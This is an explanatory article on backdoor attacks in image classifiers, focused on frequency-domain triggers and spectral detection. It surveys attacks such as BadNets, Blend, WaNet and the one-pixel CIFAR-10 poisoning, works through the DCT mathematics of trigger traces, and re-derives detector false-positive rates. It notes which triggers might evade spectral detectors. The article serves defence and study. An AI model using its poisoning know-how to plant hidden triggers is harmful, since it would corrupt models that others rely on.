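# Frequency-domain triggers and spectral detection in image backdoors

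## What is a backdoor trigger in the frequency domain?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training or in the finished model. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but gives a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the backdoor trigger. The best-known triggers are stickers, small squares and faint overlays, which are most naturally described by the pixels they change. Any picture can also be described in the frequency domain, as a sum of waves, some slow (gradual shifts of brightness across the frame) and some rapid (edges, texture, grain). A trigger that a person would overlook in the pixels may be obvious in the frequency domain. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many common triggers leave images with more high-frequency energy than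 natural images have.

Every trigger therefore has a frequency description, but an attacker designs a frequency-domain trigger deliberately in the frequency domain. The attacker converts the image to frequencies, alters some of them and converts the result back to pixels. *FreqDoor* (2026), which applies the idea to models that handle both images and text, describes such attacks as modifying selected spectral components instead of concentrating the trigger in one region of the image.

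### A backdoor made with one brown pixel

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took photographs of cars from it, turned one pixel near the middle brown, labelled the results "cat" and mixed them into the training set. The pixel could pass for dirt on the car. In attacks of this kind, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to make the trained networks assign the attacker's label to close to 90% of the test pictures that carried the mark. The networks still scored 92 to 93% on untouched test pictures, the same as a network trained on clean data.

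This can happen when training works as intended. The network learns to use whatever predicts the label, and in the poisoned pictures the brown pixel predicts "cat" perfectly.

The example uses false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep plausible labels, so a person checking labels against pictures finds no mistake.

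### The data supplier and the outside trainer

How faint or elaborate a trigger can be depends on what the attacker controls. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can add only a few images to the training set and has no direct access to the learning system. A company that collects its training photographs online is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, call the setting black-box, because the attacker supplies data but does not know the model and cannot otherwise influence its training. The attacker can test a trigger on a substitute model, but has to choose it in advance without knowing whether the real network will learn it.

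An outside trainer has far more power. In the scenario described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a user without enough computing power sends a network design and a training set to a contractor, who returns the trained weights. The contractor may add poisoned images, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand. The user then tests the network on held-out images that the contractor has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. This test doesn't protect the user, because none of the held-out images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier this way that classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, while losing less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs.

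In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction, between "data poisoning" and "training controllable" attacks. They point out that an attacker who controls training can learn the trigger and the weights together. Comparing such an attack directly with one that only supplies data would be unfair. However, researchers don't always classify an attack the same way. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, counts as training-controllable in BackdoorBench and as black-box in LADDER.

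The distinction also affects what a defender can inspect. When the attacker supplies the data, the defender has all the poisoned images before training starts and can inspect them. A user who relies on a malicious outside trainer may never see a poisoned training image, and can first inspect a trigger when someone presents it to the working model. The same is true when attackers tamper with finished weights, a method that Abbasi and colleagues describe at levels including flipping single bits in a computer's memory.

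### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training images divided by the total number of training images. Not every paper uses this denominator. Tran and colleagues describe their 250 poisoned images as 5% of one label, which is about 0.5% of CIFAR-10 as a whole. BackdoorBench runs its attacks at five rates from 0.1% to 10%.

Two further measures describe the trained model. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to image $x$, $y$ for the true label and $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger. Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) are then

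$$\text{CA}=\Pr[f(x)=y],\qquad \text{ASR}=\Pr[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}],$$

both over test images. Taken literally, the ASR formula gives even an innocent ten-class model a score of about 10%, since a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway, unless the experimenter leaves those images out. A low ASR after some defence also does not mean that the model has recovered the right answer. Wu and colleagues measure that separately, as the share of triggered images that get their original label back.

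An ASR is hard to interpret without its poisoning rate and dataset. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images. ASR was 100%, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as the unpoisoned model's. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the same attack at the same poisoning rate had an ASR of 86.7%. Blending a faint picture over the whole image gave an ASR on Imagenette of 73.5% at 0.3% poisoning and 98.9% at 5%.

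The last measure concerns the picture and not the model. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) states in decibels how close an altered image is to the original:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean of the squared pixel changes. Higher means closer. Because it depends only on that mean, PSNR takes no account of where the changes fall or how a person would see them.

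### The transforms

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. Most of the work on backdoor spectra uses the type-II version, the one in JPEG compression. For a single colour channel $x$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the orthonormal form that Liu and colleagues use is

$$D(u,v)=N_uN_v\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c=0}^{W-1}x(r,c)\cos\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{2H}\cos\frac{(2c+1)v\pi}{2W},$$

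with $N_u=\sqrt{1/H}$ for $u=0$ and $\sqrt{2/H}$ otherwise, and $N_v$ likewise with $W$ in place of $H$. Each pair $(u,v)$ picks out one fixed pattern of light and dark. The coefficient $D(u,v)$ is the amount of that pattern in the image, and papers often call the pair a frequency band. A larger $u$ means faster change from top to bottom, a larger $v$ faster change from left to right. $D(0,0)$ has no variation at all and records the average brightness. To get the image back, one multiplies every pattern by its coefficient and adds them up:

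$$x(r,c)=\sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\sum_{v=0}^{W-1}N_uN_v\,D(u,v)\cos\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{2H}\cos\frac{(2c+1)v\pi}{2W}.$$

The weights $N_u$ and $N_v$ set the scale of every number that follows. In the appendix of Zeng and colleagues, the weights are half as large in each direction, so the coefficients are a quarter of the orthonormal size. This doesn't change the shape of a spectrum, but it would mislead anyone comparing a perturbation of "size 10" across papers. Some authors transform the image in small blocks, as JPEG does with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and then a band is a position inside every block rather than a single pattern across the picture.

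The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) uses complex waves instead:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c=0}^{W-1}x(r,c)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ur}{H}+\frac{vc}{W}\right)}=A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}.$$

Here $A$ is the amplitude, the strength of a wave, and $\varphi$ is the phase, which fixes where its crests fall. A DCT coefficient is a single real number, so it has no separate amplitude and phase. For ordinary images, the DFT coefficients come in pairs, at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, with equal amplitude and opposite phase. Anyone who edits one coefficient has to edit its partner to match, or the inverse transform no longer yields real pixel values.

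Phase carries most of a picture's layout. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001), in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, note that an analysis of amplitude alone ignores the position of edges and objects. Human vision may also depend more on phase than on amplitude. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes an experiment that swapped the amplitudes and phases of two kinds of medical image, after which the visual after-effects followed the phase. The two kinds had similar amplitudes before the swap, so this is fairly weak evidence that amplitude is unimportant. But it helps explain why an attacker might prefer to alter amplitude and leave phase alone.

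DCT and DFT waves run across the whole picture (or the whole block), so you cannot tell from a single coefficient that fine texture appears only in the top right corner. A wavelet transform can locate such texture because it uses short ripples, each confined to one area, one orientation and one range of frequencies. Usually, one step splits the image into a half-size smooth version and three half-size maps of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, and the next step splits the smooth version again. Locating detail this way makes the measure of its frequency coarser.

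### Reading the two kinds of map

Papers usually show a spectrum as a heatmap, in one of two layouts. A DCT map has low frequencies at the top left and high ones at the bottom right. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) plots it on a logarithmic scale, because the coefficients shrink so fast towards high frequencies that a linear plot would show little beyond one bright corner. A raw DFT array also has its zero frequency in a corner, but its highest frequencies are in the middle. Most authors therefore shift it so that low frequencies are at the centre and high ones towards the edges, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) does.

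| Bright spot at | DCT map | Centred DFT map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left corner | Average brightness and slow changes | Finest diagonal detail |
| Centre | Middling frequencies | Average brightness and slow changes |
| Top right corner | Fine change from left to right, little from top to bottom | Finest diagonal detail |
| Bottom right corner | Finest detail in both directions | Finest diagonal detail |

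The DFT and DCT also number frequencies differently. Index 10 means ten full waves across the image in the DFT but five in the DCT, because the DCT counts half-waves. A "Fourier heatmap", as Yin and colleagues use the term, plots a model's error rate, not an image's spectrum. Each point shows how often the model errs when one Fourier pattern is added to its inputs.

### Adding a trigger adds its spectrum

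Both transforms are linear. If $\delta$ is the difference between the triggered image and the original, then

$$D(x+\delta)=D(x)+D(\delta),$$

and the same holds for $F$. The spectrum of a triggered image is the spectrum of the clean image plus that of the change, even when the trigger covers pixels up instead of adding to them, as a sticker does. There are two catches. The rule applies to the complex DFT values and not to amplitudes, since two waves with opposed phases can cancel. And an image file stores whole numbers within a fixed range, so the $\delta$ that survives rounding and clipping is not quite the one the attacker designed.

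Someone with both the clean and triggered versions of a picture could subtract one from the other to find the trigger's spectrum, but a defender has only one version and must compare it with what clean pictures generally look like.

### Equal size in coefficients and in pixels

The orthonormal DCT preserves squared distance:

$$\sum_{r,c}\delta(r,c)^2=\sum_{u,v}D(\delta)(u,v)^2.$$

So a change of a given total size in the coefficients has the same total size in the pixels. (The DFT as written above does this up to a constant factor, $HW$.)

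In a 32 by 32 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, raising one coefficient with $u$ and $v$ both above zero by 1 adds a faint ripple across all 1,024 pixels. No pixel changes by more than 1/16, or about 16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The squared pixel changes add up to 1, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. Changing a single pixel from black to white in the original image gives the same sum and the same PSNR, though the two results look very different. Tajalli and colleagues met this problem in their measurements, where distances that sum over all pixels can rate a small patch as a minor change, while a measure of the largest single change rates it as a large one.

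PSNR also doesn't depend on frequency. Moving the whole ripple from a low band to a high one leaves the score unchanged, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. A high PSNR therefore shows that a trigger is small, but not that it is hard to find in the spectrum.

### What natural images look like

Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, because brightness and colour mostly change gradually and sharp edges are scarce. Averaged over many pictures, power (squared amplitude) falls with frequency $f$ roughly as

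$$S(f)\propto\frac{1}{f^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\approx 2.$$

Some authors state the same law for amplitude, which falls roughly as $1/f$. The two versions agree, but their exponents are easy to mix up.

Reinhard and colleagues report an average of 1.87 for about 4,000 outdoor photographs, but the image collections that machine-learning researchers use seem to have values a little above the classic 2. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives 2.46 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used in computer vision. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) finds 2.45 for Aesthetics-Train-V2, over 100,000 pictures cropped and resized to 512 by 512 pixels. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, measured all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and got 2.70. The studies used different kinds of pictures and fitting procedures, so differences in the second decimal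 place probably mean little.

The exponent determines how much natural signal there is to hide a trigger at each frequency. The finest wave that a picture 32 pixels wide can hold has 16 cycles. With an exponent of 2, a coefficient at that frequency has on average 1/256 of the power of one at a single cycle; with an exponent of 2.70, it has about 1/1,800. A change that would be negligible in a low-frequency coefficient can therefore be larger than the natural signal in a high-frequency one. Yin and colleagues note that random pixel noise has equal strength at all frequencies but counts as a high-frequency disturbance relative to a natural image, because the image has so little power at high frequencies.

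These figures are averages, and individual images vary considerably. The average of 1.87 has a standard deviation of 0.43, and Reinhard and colleagues note that sky has very different statistics from trees. Power also varies with direction, and horizons and tree trunks help concentrate it along the vertical and horizontal axes. A detector that examines one image at a time has to allow for this variation, and a trigger's chance of escaping detection depends on both the average and the spread of clean images at the coefficients it changes.

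### "Spectral signatures" are something else

In the well-known "spectral signatures" defence of Tran and colleagues, from the same 2018 paper as the brown pixel, "spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix in linear algebra, not to image frequencies. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the network's internal feature vectors for the images in each class. After subtracting their mean, the defender finds the direction in which the vectors vary most (the top singular vector) and scores each image by its squared component along that direction. Poisoned images tend to score highest, so the defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains the network again.

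In one test by Tran and colleagues, adding mislabelled planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. When they tried the same calculation directly on the input images, the signal was too weak to detect. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process source code instead of images.

The two meanings of "spectral" are easy to confuse, since LADDER uses the word for image frequencies and also lists Spectral Signature among the existing defences. An attack that evades that 2018 defence has kept its images from standing out in a network's internal features, but its trigger may still be clearly visible on a DCT map.

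## Why do many ordinary triggers leave high-frequency traces?

Zeng and colleagues borrowed their method from research on fake photographs. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* averaged the DCT maps of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures and compared the two averages. Zeng and colleagues did the same with clean and triggered pictures, using eight triggers from earlier attacks. They averaged the maps of 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for PubFig, a set of larger photographs of public figures' faces.

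| Trigger | Change to the picture | CIFAR-10 | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square over a small area | Yes | Yes |
| Trojan square | Small square pattern over one area | Yes | Yes |
| Nature | Picture of something recognisable over one area | Yes | Yes |
| Trojan watermark | Large mark added on top | Yes | Yes |
| Blend | Faint Hello Kitty over the whole picture | Yes | Yes |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | Noise with a limit on its total squared size | Yes | No |
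| $\ell_0$ invisible | Changes to a limited number of pixels | Yes | No |
| GAN trigger | Generated facial feature, such as a smile | No | Yes |

The gaps exist because the two invisible triggers came from work on small images, and CIFAR-10 images are too small for the face generator.

Every triggered set had strong high-frequency components that the clean set lacked. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on German and Chinese traffic signs, so it doesn't depend on one kind of picture. The evidence so far is only visual, because the maps show where a triggered set is brighter than a clean one without quantifying the difference. The PubFig maps also clip values to between 1.5 and 4.5 to bring out the contrast, so their brightness can't be compared with that of the CIFAR-10 maps.

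### Small patches

A few low-frequency waves can reproduce an area of gradually changing colour, but a sudden step in brightness needs high-frequency ones. A small patch is mostly edge, so it needs them too. The extreme case is a single pixel, like the brown one on the cars. Averaged over all positions in a 32 by 32 image, a one-pixel change has 1/16 of its energy (the sum of squared coefficients) in the lowest 8 by 8 DCT coefficients. Those 64 coefficients are also 1/16 of the total, so the energy is not concentrated at low frequencies.

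A 4 by 4 patch is smoother than that, and its spectrum is easy to work out. Suppose the patch sits in the top left corner of a 32 by 32 greyscale image and raises the brightness by the same amount everywhere inside it. The change is then the product of two one-dimensional steps, one down the rows and one across the columns, and so is its DCT. For a step of height 1 covering the first 4 of 32 pixels, the orthonormal DCT is

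$$S(0)=\frac{4}{\sqrt{32}},\qquad S(u)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{32}}\sum_{r=0}^{3}\cos\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{64}=\frac14\cdot\frac{\sin(u\pi/8)}{2\sin(u\pi/64)}\quad(u>0).$$

The squares for $u=0$ to $7$ are 0.500, 0.950, 0.813, 0.619, 0.411, 0.226, 0.093 and 0.020, which add up to 3.632. The step has four pixels of height 1, so its total energy is 4, and the low-frequency share is

$$\frac{3.632}{4}\approx 0.908.$$

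In two dimensions the shares multiply, so the lowest 8 by 8 coefficients hold $0.908^2\approx 0.82$ of the patch's energy and the other 960 hold about 18%. These shares do not depend on the height of the step.

Moving the same patch to the middle of the image raises the share of its energy outside the lowest 8 by 8 coefficients to 47%. The DCT treats a picture as if there were a mirror along each border, so a corner patch continues smoothly into its reflection and has only two real edges, while a patch in the middle has four. An 8 by 8 corner patch has only 9% of its energy outside the low block, but it has four times as much total energy as the small patch, so its high-frequency energy is about twice as large. This is roughly as expected, since its edges are twice as long.

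### Why the smaller part gives the patch away

Most of the patch's energy is at low frequencies, where photographs have enough power to hide it. The rest is at higher frequencies, where photographs have little power and the patch stands out more. The patch's squared coefficient falls by a factor of nearly 60 between $(1,1)$, a very slow variation, and $(28,1)$, a rapid change from top to bottom with almost none from left to right. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) fits the variance of CIFAR-10's DCT coefficients with an approximate $1/k^2$ law, where $k$ is the distance from the zero-frequency corner of the map. Under that law, the power of a natural image falls by a factor of about 390 over the same range. With Mao and Li's steeper exponent of 2.70, it falls by a factor of about 3,200. Relative to the photograph, the patch is therefore roughly 7 to 54 times as prominent at $(28,1)$ as at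 $(1,1)$. The true figure may be lower, because real photographs have extra power along the axes.

The total share of energy outside the lowest 8 by 8 block is less helpful. Excluding average brightness, an exact $1/k^2$ law puts about 30% of a natural image's energy there, which is more than the patch's 18%, while an exponent of 2.70 puts 8 or 9% there. So the 18% wouldn't look suspicious as a total. Its distribution is unusual, though, because the patch is far too strong at some coefficients where a photograph has hardly any energy, mainly along the top and left edges of the DCT map. Towards the bottom right corner, the patch fades almost as fast as the photograph, or faster. It adds nothing in the rows and columns numbered 8, 16 and 24, where $\sin(u\pi/8)$ is zero.

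A real sticker is slightly more complicated than this calculation because it also removes whatever was underneath. Over a clear sky, the change is nearly the uniform patch described above, but over grass, the removed texture also contributes to the difference.

### Watermarks and blended pictures

A large overlay has no small area to give it a broad spectrum. Zeng and colleagues attribute its trace partly to weaker correlation between neighbouring pixels. In a photograph, neighbours are usually similar. If pixel values have variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbours have correlation $\rho$, the mean squared difference between neighbours is

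$$E\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big]=2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If neighbouring pixels become less correlated while the overall variance stays the same, the differences between them grow, and power must have moved towards high frequencies. This is because subtracting each pixel from its neighbour nearly removes a slow wave but doubles the amplitude of the fastest one. Formally, the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation between pixels at each distance (*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, 2025).

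This fits a watermark, whose outlines have no relation to the objects they cross. The explanation seems incomplete for the blend attack, which Zeng and colleagues describe as combining two unrelated images. Suppose the attacker mixes a picture $x$ with an overlay $t$ in the proportions $1-w$ and $w$. If the photographs have average power $S$ at some high frequency, the average power of the mixtures is about

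$$(1-w)^2S+w^2|D(t)|^2.$$

When $t$ is itself a typical photograph, both terms fall with frequency in the same way, so the mixture has no larger share of high frequencies than either picture, even if the two are unrelated. Its average power is also lower. For the mixture to exceed the clean level at a given frequency, the overlay's power there must be more than $(2-w)/w$ times the photographs' average, which is nine times when $w$ is 0.2.

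A cartoon with crisp outlines could plausibly exceed that at many high frequencies. If an attacker adds the overlay without dimming the original picture, any overlay raises the average power, and clipping pixels that become too bright adds more edges. So the trace probably comes more from the overlay's spectrum and the way the attacker applies it than from the two pictures being unrelated. A soft, blurry overlay could leave much less of a trace.

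### Noise with a size limit

The $\ell_2$ trigger is faint noise, optimised under a limit on the sum of its squared pixel changes. Zeng and colleagues call this kind of noise intrinsically high-frequency. The limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts changes at all frequencies equally. When Zeng and colleagues later optimised their own trigger, they found that following a network's gradients produced sharp local spikes, and they had to filter the pattern at every step to make it smooth.

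There is also a reason why high frequencies are attractive to an attacker. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, measure how far a fixed pattern $\delta$ moves images relative to their natural variation:

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean images. A change of a given size scores higher in a direction where clean images vary little. Such directions are mostly high frequencies, as Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, found when they matched the directions of least variance in image collections to Fourier patterns. Under a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, Yang and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring brightness pattern is a one-pixel checkerboard, the fastest alternation that an image can hold.

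If the frequency coefficients are independent, the same score is the sum over frequencies of the trigger's squared coefficient divided by the natural power at that frequency. A defender would calculate roughly the same quantity to find the trigger. A pattern that stands out from natural variation may be easier for a network to learn from a few examples, but it is also easier to find for anyone who knows what clean spectra look like. The score doesn't determine whether a particular network will learn the pattern. Yang and colleagues treat that as a separate question and test it by experiment.

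The $\ell_0$ trigger limits the number of pixels that change but not the total size of the change. Zeng and colleagues group it with the local patches, and it leaves a high-frequency trace for the same reason the patches do.

### Pictures from a generator

The last of the eight triggers is a fake facial feature made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that detects fakes. Its trace comes from the way the GAN builds a picture, starting from a short list of numbers and enlarging it in stages, usually doubling the height and width each time. If a stage spaces out the old pixels and puts zeros between them, a copy of the low-frequency content appears at high frequencies. Smoothing weakens the copy but doesn't completely remove it.

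*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* tested this by training three versions of StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs of bedrooms. One version filled each gap by copying the nearest pixel. The other two also smoothed the result, one with a short filter and the other with a longer one. The spectra became smoother, and the artifacts less severe, as the filter got longer. This is good evidence that upsampling causes at least part of the trace, since the three versions differed in little else.

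The high-frequency trace left by a GAN-based trigger is limited evidence of a backdoor because it comes from the generator, not from the attack. A harmless photo filter built on the same kind of network would presumably leave the same trace, so a defender who rejected every picture with it would also reject harmless ones. Zeng and colleagues also examined only one GAN trigger on one set of faces, and newer generators may leave different traces.

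### Average maps and single pictures

A clear difference between two average maps doesn't mean that every triggered picture differs clearly from every clean one. For one picture, the squared coefficient after adding a trigger is

$$D(x+\delta)^2=D(x)^2+2D(x)D(\delta)+D(\delta)^2.$$

The middle term is positive for some pictures and negative for others. Over thousands of pictures it mostly cancels at high frequencies, so the map shows the clean power plus the trigger's power. In a single picture it can make the trigger look stronger than it is, or reduce the energy at a coefficient below the clean picture's.

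The power at a given frequency also varies greatly from one clean picture to another. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) use a theorem that, for large images whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the power at one Fourier frequency has a standard deviation equal to its mean. They found that this holds approximately for CIFAR-10. Averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the spread a hundredfold, to about 1% of the mean. (For a DCT coefficient, which has no separate phase, the same reasoning gives about 1.4%.) A trigger that raises the power at one frequency by 10% would therefore be measurable in the average of 10,000 pictures but lost in ordinary variation in any single picture.

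It may still be possible to detect a trigger in a single picture. Torralba and Weiss also found that most pairs of Fourier coefficients are nearly independent across CIFAR-10, so weak evidence from hundreds of them can add up. The average maps can't show whether it adds up to enough, so Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a detector on individual pictures.

### Triggers missing from the survey

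None of the eight triggers was a sinusoid, although the SIG attack, which adds a fixed sinusoidal wave to pictures of the target class, already existed. A wave's energy is concentrated around its frequency, so its trace depends on the frequency the attacker picks. Three full cycles across a 32-pixel image fall near DCT index 6, inside the lowest 8 by 8 block, while twelve cycles fall near index 24, where a photograph has little power. Both waves cover the whole picture and can have the same PSNR, but only the twelve-cycle wave leaves a high-frequency artifact.

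Warping was missing too. An attack such as WaNet slightly moves a picture's existing content instead of adding a pattern, so the change depends closely on the picture and has no fixed spectrum that could be added to the clean one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies elastic distortion, a similar operation, as affecting both low and high frequencies, each less strongly than fog or blur affects its own part of the spectrum. The paper studies image corruption, not backdoors, so the comparison is only suggestive. Warping also interpolates between pixels, which usually softens fine detail. Its trace could therefore be a slight shortage of high-frequency energy, which a defender looking only for an excess would miss.

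## How well can a detector find poisoned images from their spectra?

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from a single picture's DCT coefficients whether the picture is clean. It caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average. The paper does not give the share of clean pictures that the classifier wrongly flagged, but we can calculate it from the published numbers. It ranges from about 1% to 76%, depending mainly on which clean pictures were used to train the classifier.

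### Training with stand-in triggers

A defender does not know what the trigger looks like, so the training set needs substitutes. Zeng and colleagues altered clean pictures at random in five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size and position
- a rectangle of random size, position and pixel value
- Gaussian noise
- shadows of random shape
- a faint copy of another picture from the same dataset, blended in

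The detector was a classifier trained to distinguish clean images from altered ones by their DCTs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 50,000 images of each kind.

This detector uses neither the labels nor the network under attack. A defender can run it over a training set before training starts, or over the images people submit to a trained model. The second use works even if a malicious outside party trained the model.

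In the tests, half of the images were clean and half carried one of the eight triggers from the survey. The 98.5% is an unweighted average over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, with seven on CIFAR-10, seven on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and six on PubFig faces. The lowest of the 20 was 90.5%, for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10.

None of these triggers appeared in the detector's training set, but some of the substitutes closely resemble them. A random white rectangle is much like the BadNets square, and the Blend attack, like one of the substitutes, mixes in another picture. The result is therefore good evidence that the detector recognises new examples of the kinds of trigger it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it recognises other kinds.

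### The same test on pixels

Zeng and colleagues also trained detectors on the pixels, without the DCT. On CIFAR-10, the pixel detector caught 26% of triggered pictures on average, against 98% for the DCT detector. Both wrongly flagged about 2% of clean pictures. On PubFig, the pixel detector caught 68% to 92% of triggered faces, depending on the trigger, but it also flagged about 67% of clean ones. For the generated facial feature, it did no better than chance.

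The DCT probably helps the detector by giving each frequency a fixed place in the input. Fine detail that is faint and scattered in the pixels always appears in the same region of the DCT, where a small classifier can learn to detect it. The transform adds no information, because the pixels can be recovered from the coefficients, so a larger network with more training data might manage without it.

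### Image size and the choice of network

Poisoned images are easier to detect when they are larger. Above about 160 pixels in width, a linear classifier, which multiplies each coefficient by a weight and adds up the results, was enough. Zeng and colleagues used one for PubFig, at 224 by 224 pixels. They attribute the difference to larger images having more high-frequency coefficients where the trace can appear.

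At 32 by 32 pixels, a linear classifier caught 28% of images with the BadNets square and wrongly flagged 21% of clean images. Zeng and colleagues tried eight designs on CIFAR-10 and chose a network with six convolutional layers, the only one in that comparison that caught at least 90% of the images with each trigger. A five-layer version had almost the same accuracy on its training data (98.58% against 98.64%) but caught 77% of images with the BadNets square.

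Zeng and colleagues chose the network by its results on the same triggers that they report, which somewhat weakens the claim that the detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack. A defender with only the random alterations would have seen two networks that looked equally good, and might easily have picked the worse one.

### Working out the false positives

Abbasi and colleagues list the true-positive and false-positive rates together as the usual measures for a trigger detector. Zeng and colleagues give the first, along with the detector's overall accuracy. Because exactly half of each test set is clean, these two numbers determine the other. Let $d$ be the share of triggered pictures caught, $s$ the share of clean pictures passed and $a$ the overall accuracy. Then

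$$a=\frac{d+s}{2},\qquad s=2a-d,\qquad \text{FPR}=1-s=1-2a+d,$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate.

For the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, $a$ is 94.10% and $d$ is 90.50%, so the detector passed 97.70% of clean images and wrongly flagged 2.3%. The rates are the same to within rounding for the other six triggers, as expected if the clean half of the test set stayed the same.

On GTSRB, the false-positive rate was 12.1%, or about one clean sign in eight. On PubFig, it was about 1.4% for five of the six triggers. For the sixth, the generated facial feature, the rate works out to 12.1%, but this may be a copying error, because the two published numbers it is based on are identical to those for the watermark on GTSRB.

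### Detectors trained on other pictures

All of these results assume that the defender has a large clean dataset similar to the images being checked. This assumption is awkward for cleaning a suspect training set, because a defender with tens of thousands of clean traffic sign images could train on those instead.

Zeng and colleagues therefore tested each detector on datasets it had not been trained on. They also tried tuning each detector with 100 clean pictures from the new dataset and 100 randomly altered versions of them, and kept these pictures out of the test set. The false-positive rates below come from the same formula.

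| Trained on | Tested on | Clean flagged, untuned | Clean flagged, tuned | Triggered caught, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 63% | 17% | 46–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese signs | 76% | 25% | 84–100% |
| German signs | Chinese signs | 71% | 33% | 87–100% |
| CIFAR-10 and German signs | Chinese signs | 61% | 29% | 90–100% |

(The 17% holds for six of the seven triggers. The numbers for the seventh, the Nature picture, imply 9%, which is hard to explain if the clean signs were the same.)

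Without tuning, the detectors still caught 86% to 100% of triggered pictures, but they also flagged most of the clean ones. They had apparently learned what clean pictures look like in one dataset and treated pictures from a different dataset as abnormal. Tuning on a small amount of data helped a great deal, but the detectors still wrongly flagged between a sixth and a third of clean signs.

In one case, tuning also made detection much worse, cutting the share of German signs with the Blend trigger that the CIFAR-10 detector caught from 96.18% to 45.67%. The trigger clearly left a detectable trace, because a detector trained on German signs from the start caught 99.43%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between the two datasets. The detector's earlier tendency to flag clean signs, 63% of them, may also have contributed. Tuning trained it to classify clean German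 signs as clean, and signs with a faint overlay may have been similar enough to be classified the same way. The 100 altered pictures were divided among five kinds of alteration, so probably only about 20 were blended examples that could prevent this.

On Chinese signs, the same procedure improved the CIFAR-10 detector's results on Blend from 86% to 92%. So tuning doesn't always harm detection of overlays, but a defender can't tell in advance whether it will.

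### How many flagged pictures are poisoned?

Half of the pictures in these test sets carried a trigger. In a real training set the share would be far smaller, and clean pictures would make up more of what the detector flags. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, the share of flagged pictures that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

If 5% of 10,000 traffic-sign images were poisoned, the detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on German signs would catch about 490 of the 500 poisoned images. It would also flag 12% of the 9,500 clean ones, or 1,140 images. Only about 30% of the 1,630 flagged images would be poisoned.

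Many attacks work at poisoning rates well below 5%. *BaDExpert* (2023), which proposes a detector based on the suspect network itself, poisons only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 for attacks including BadNets and Blend. At that rate, about 2% of the flagged signs would be poisoned. With the 2.3% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, 69% of the flagged images would be poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 11% at 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, at least half of the flagged images are poisoned only if the false-positive rate is no higher than the poisoning rate.

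A defender could improve on these figures by raising the score needed to flag a picture, but the detector would then miss more triggers. Zeng and colleagues report results for only one threshold. They also trained their detector on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, a mix that poorly matches a dataset where triggers are rare.

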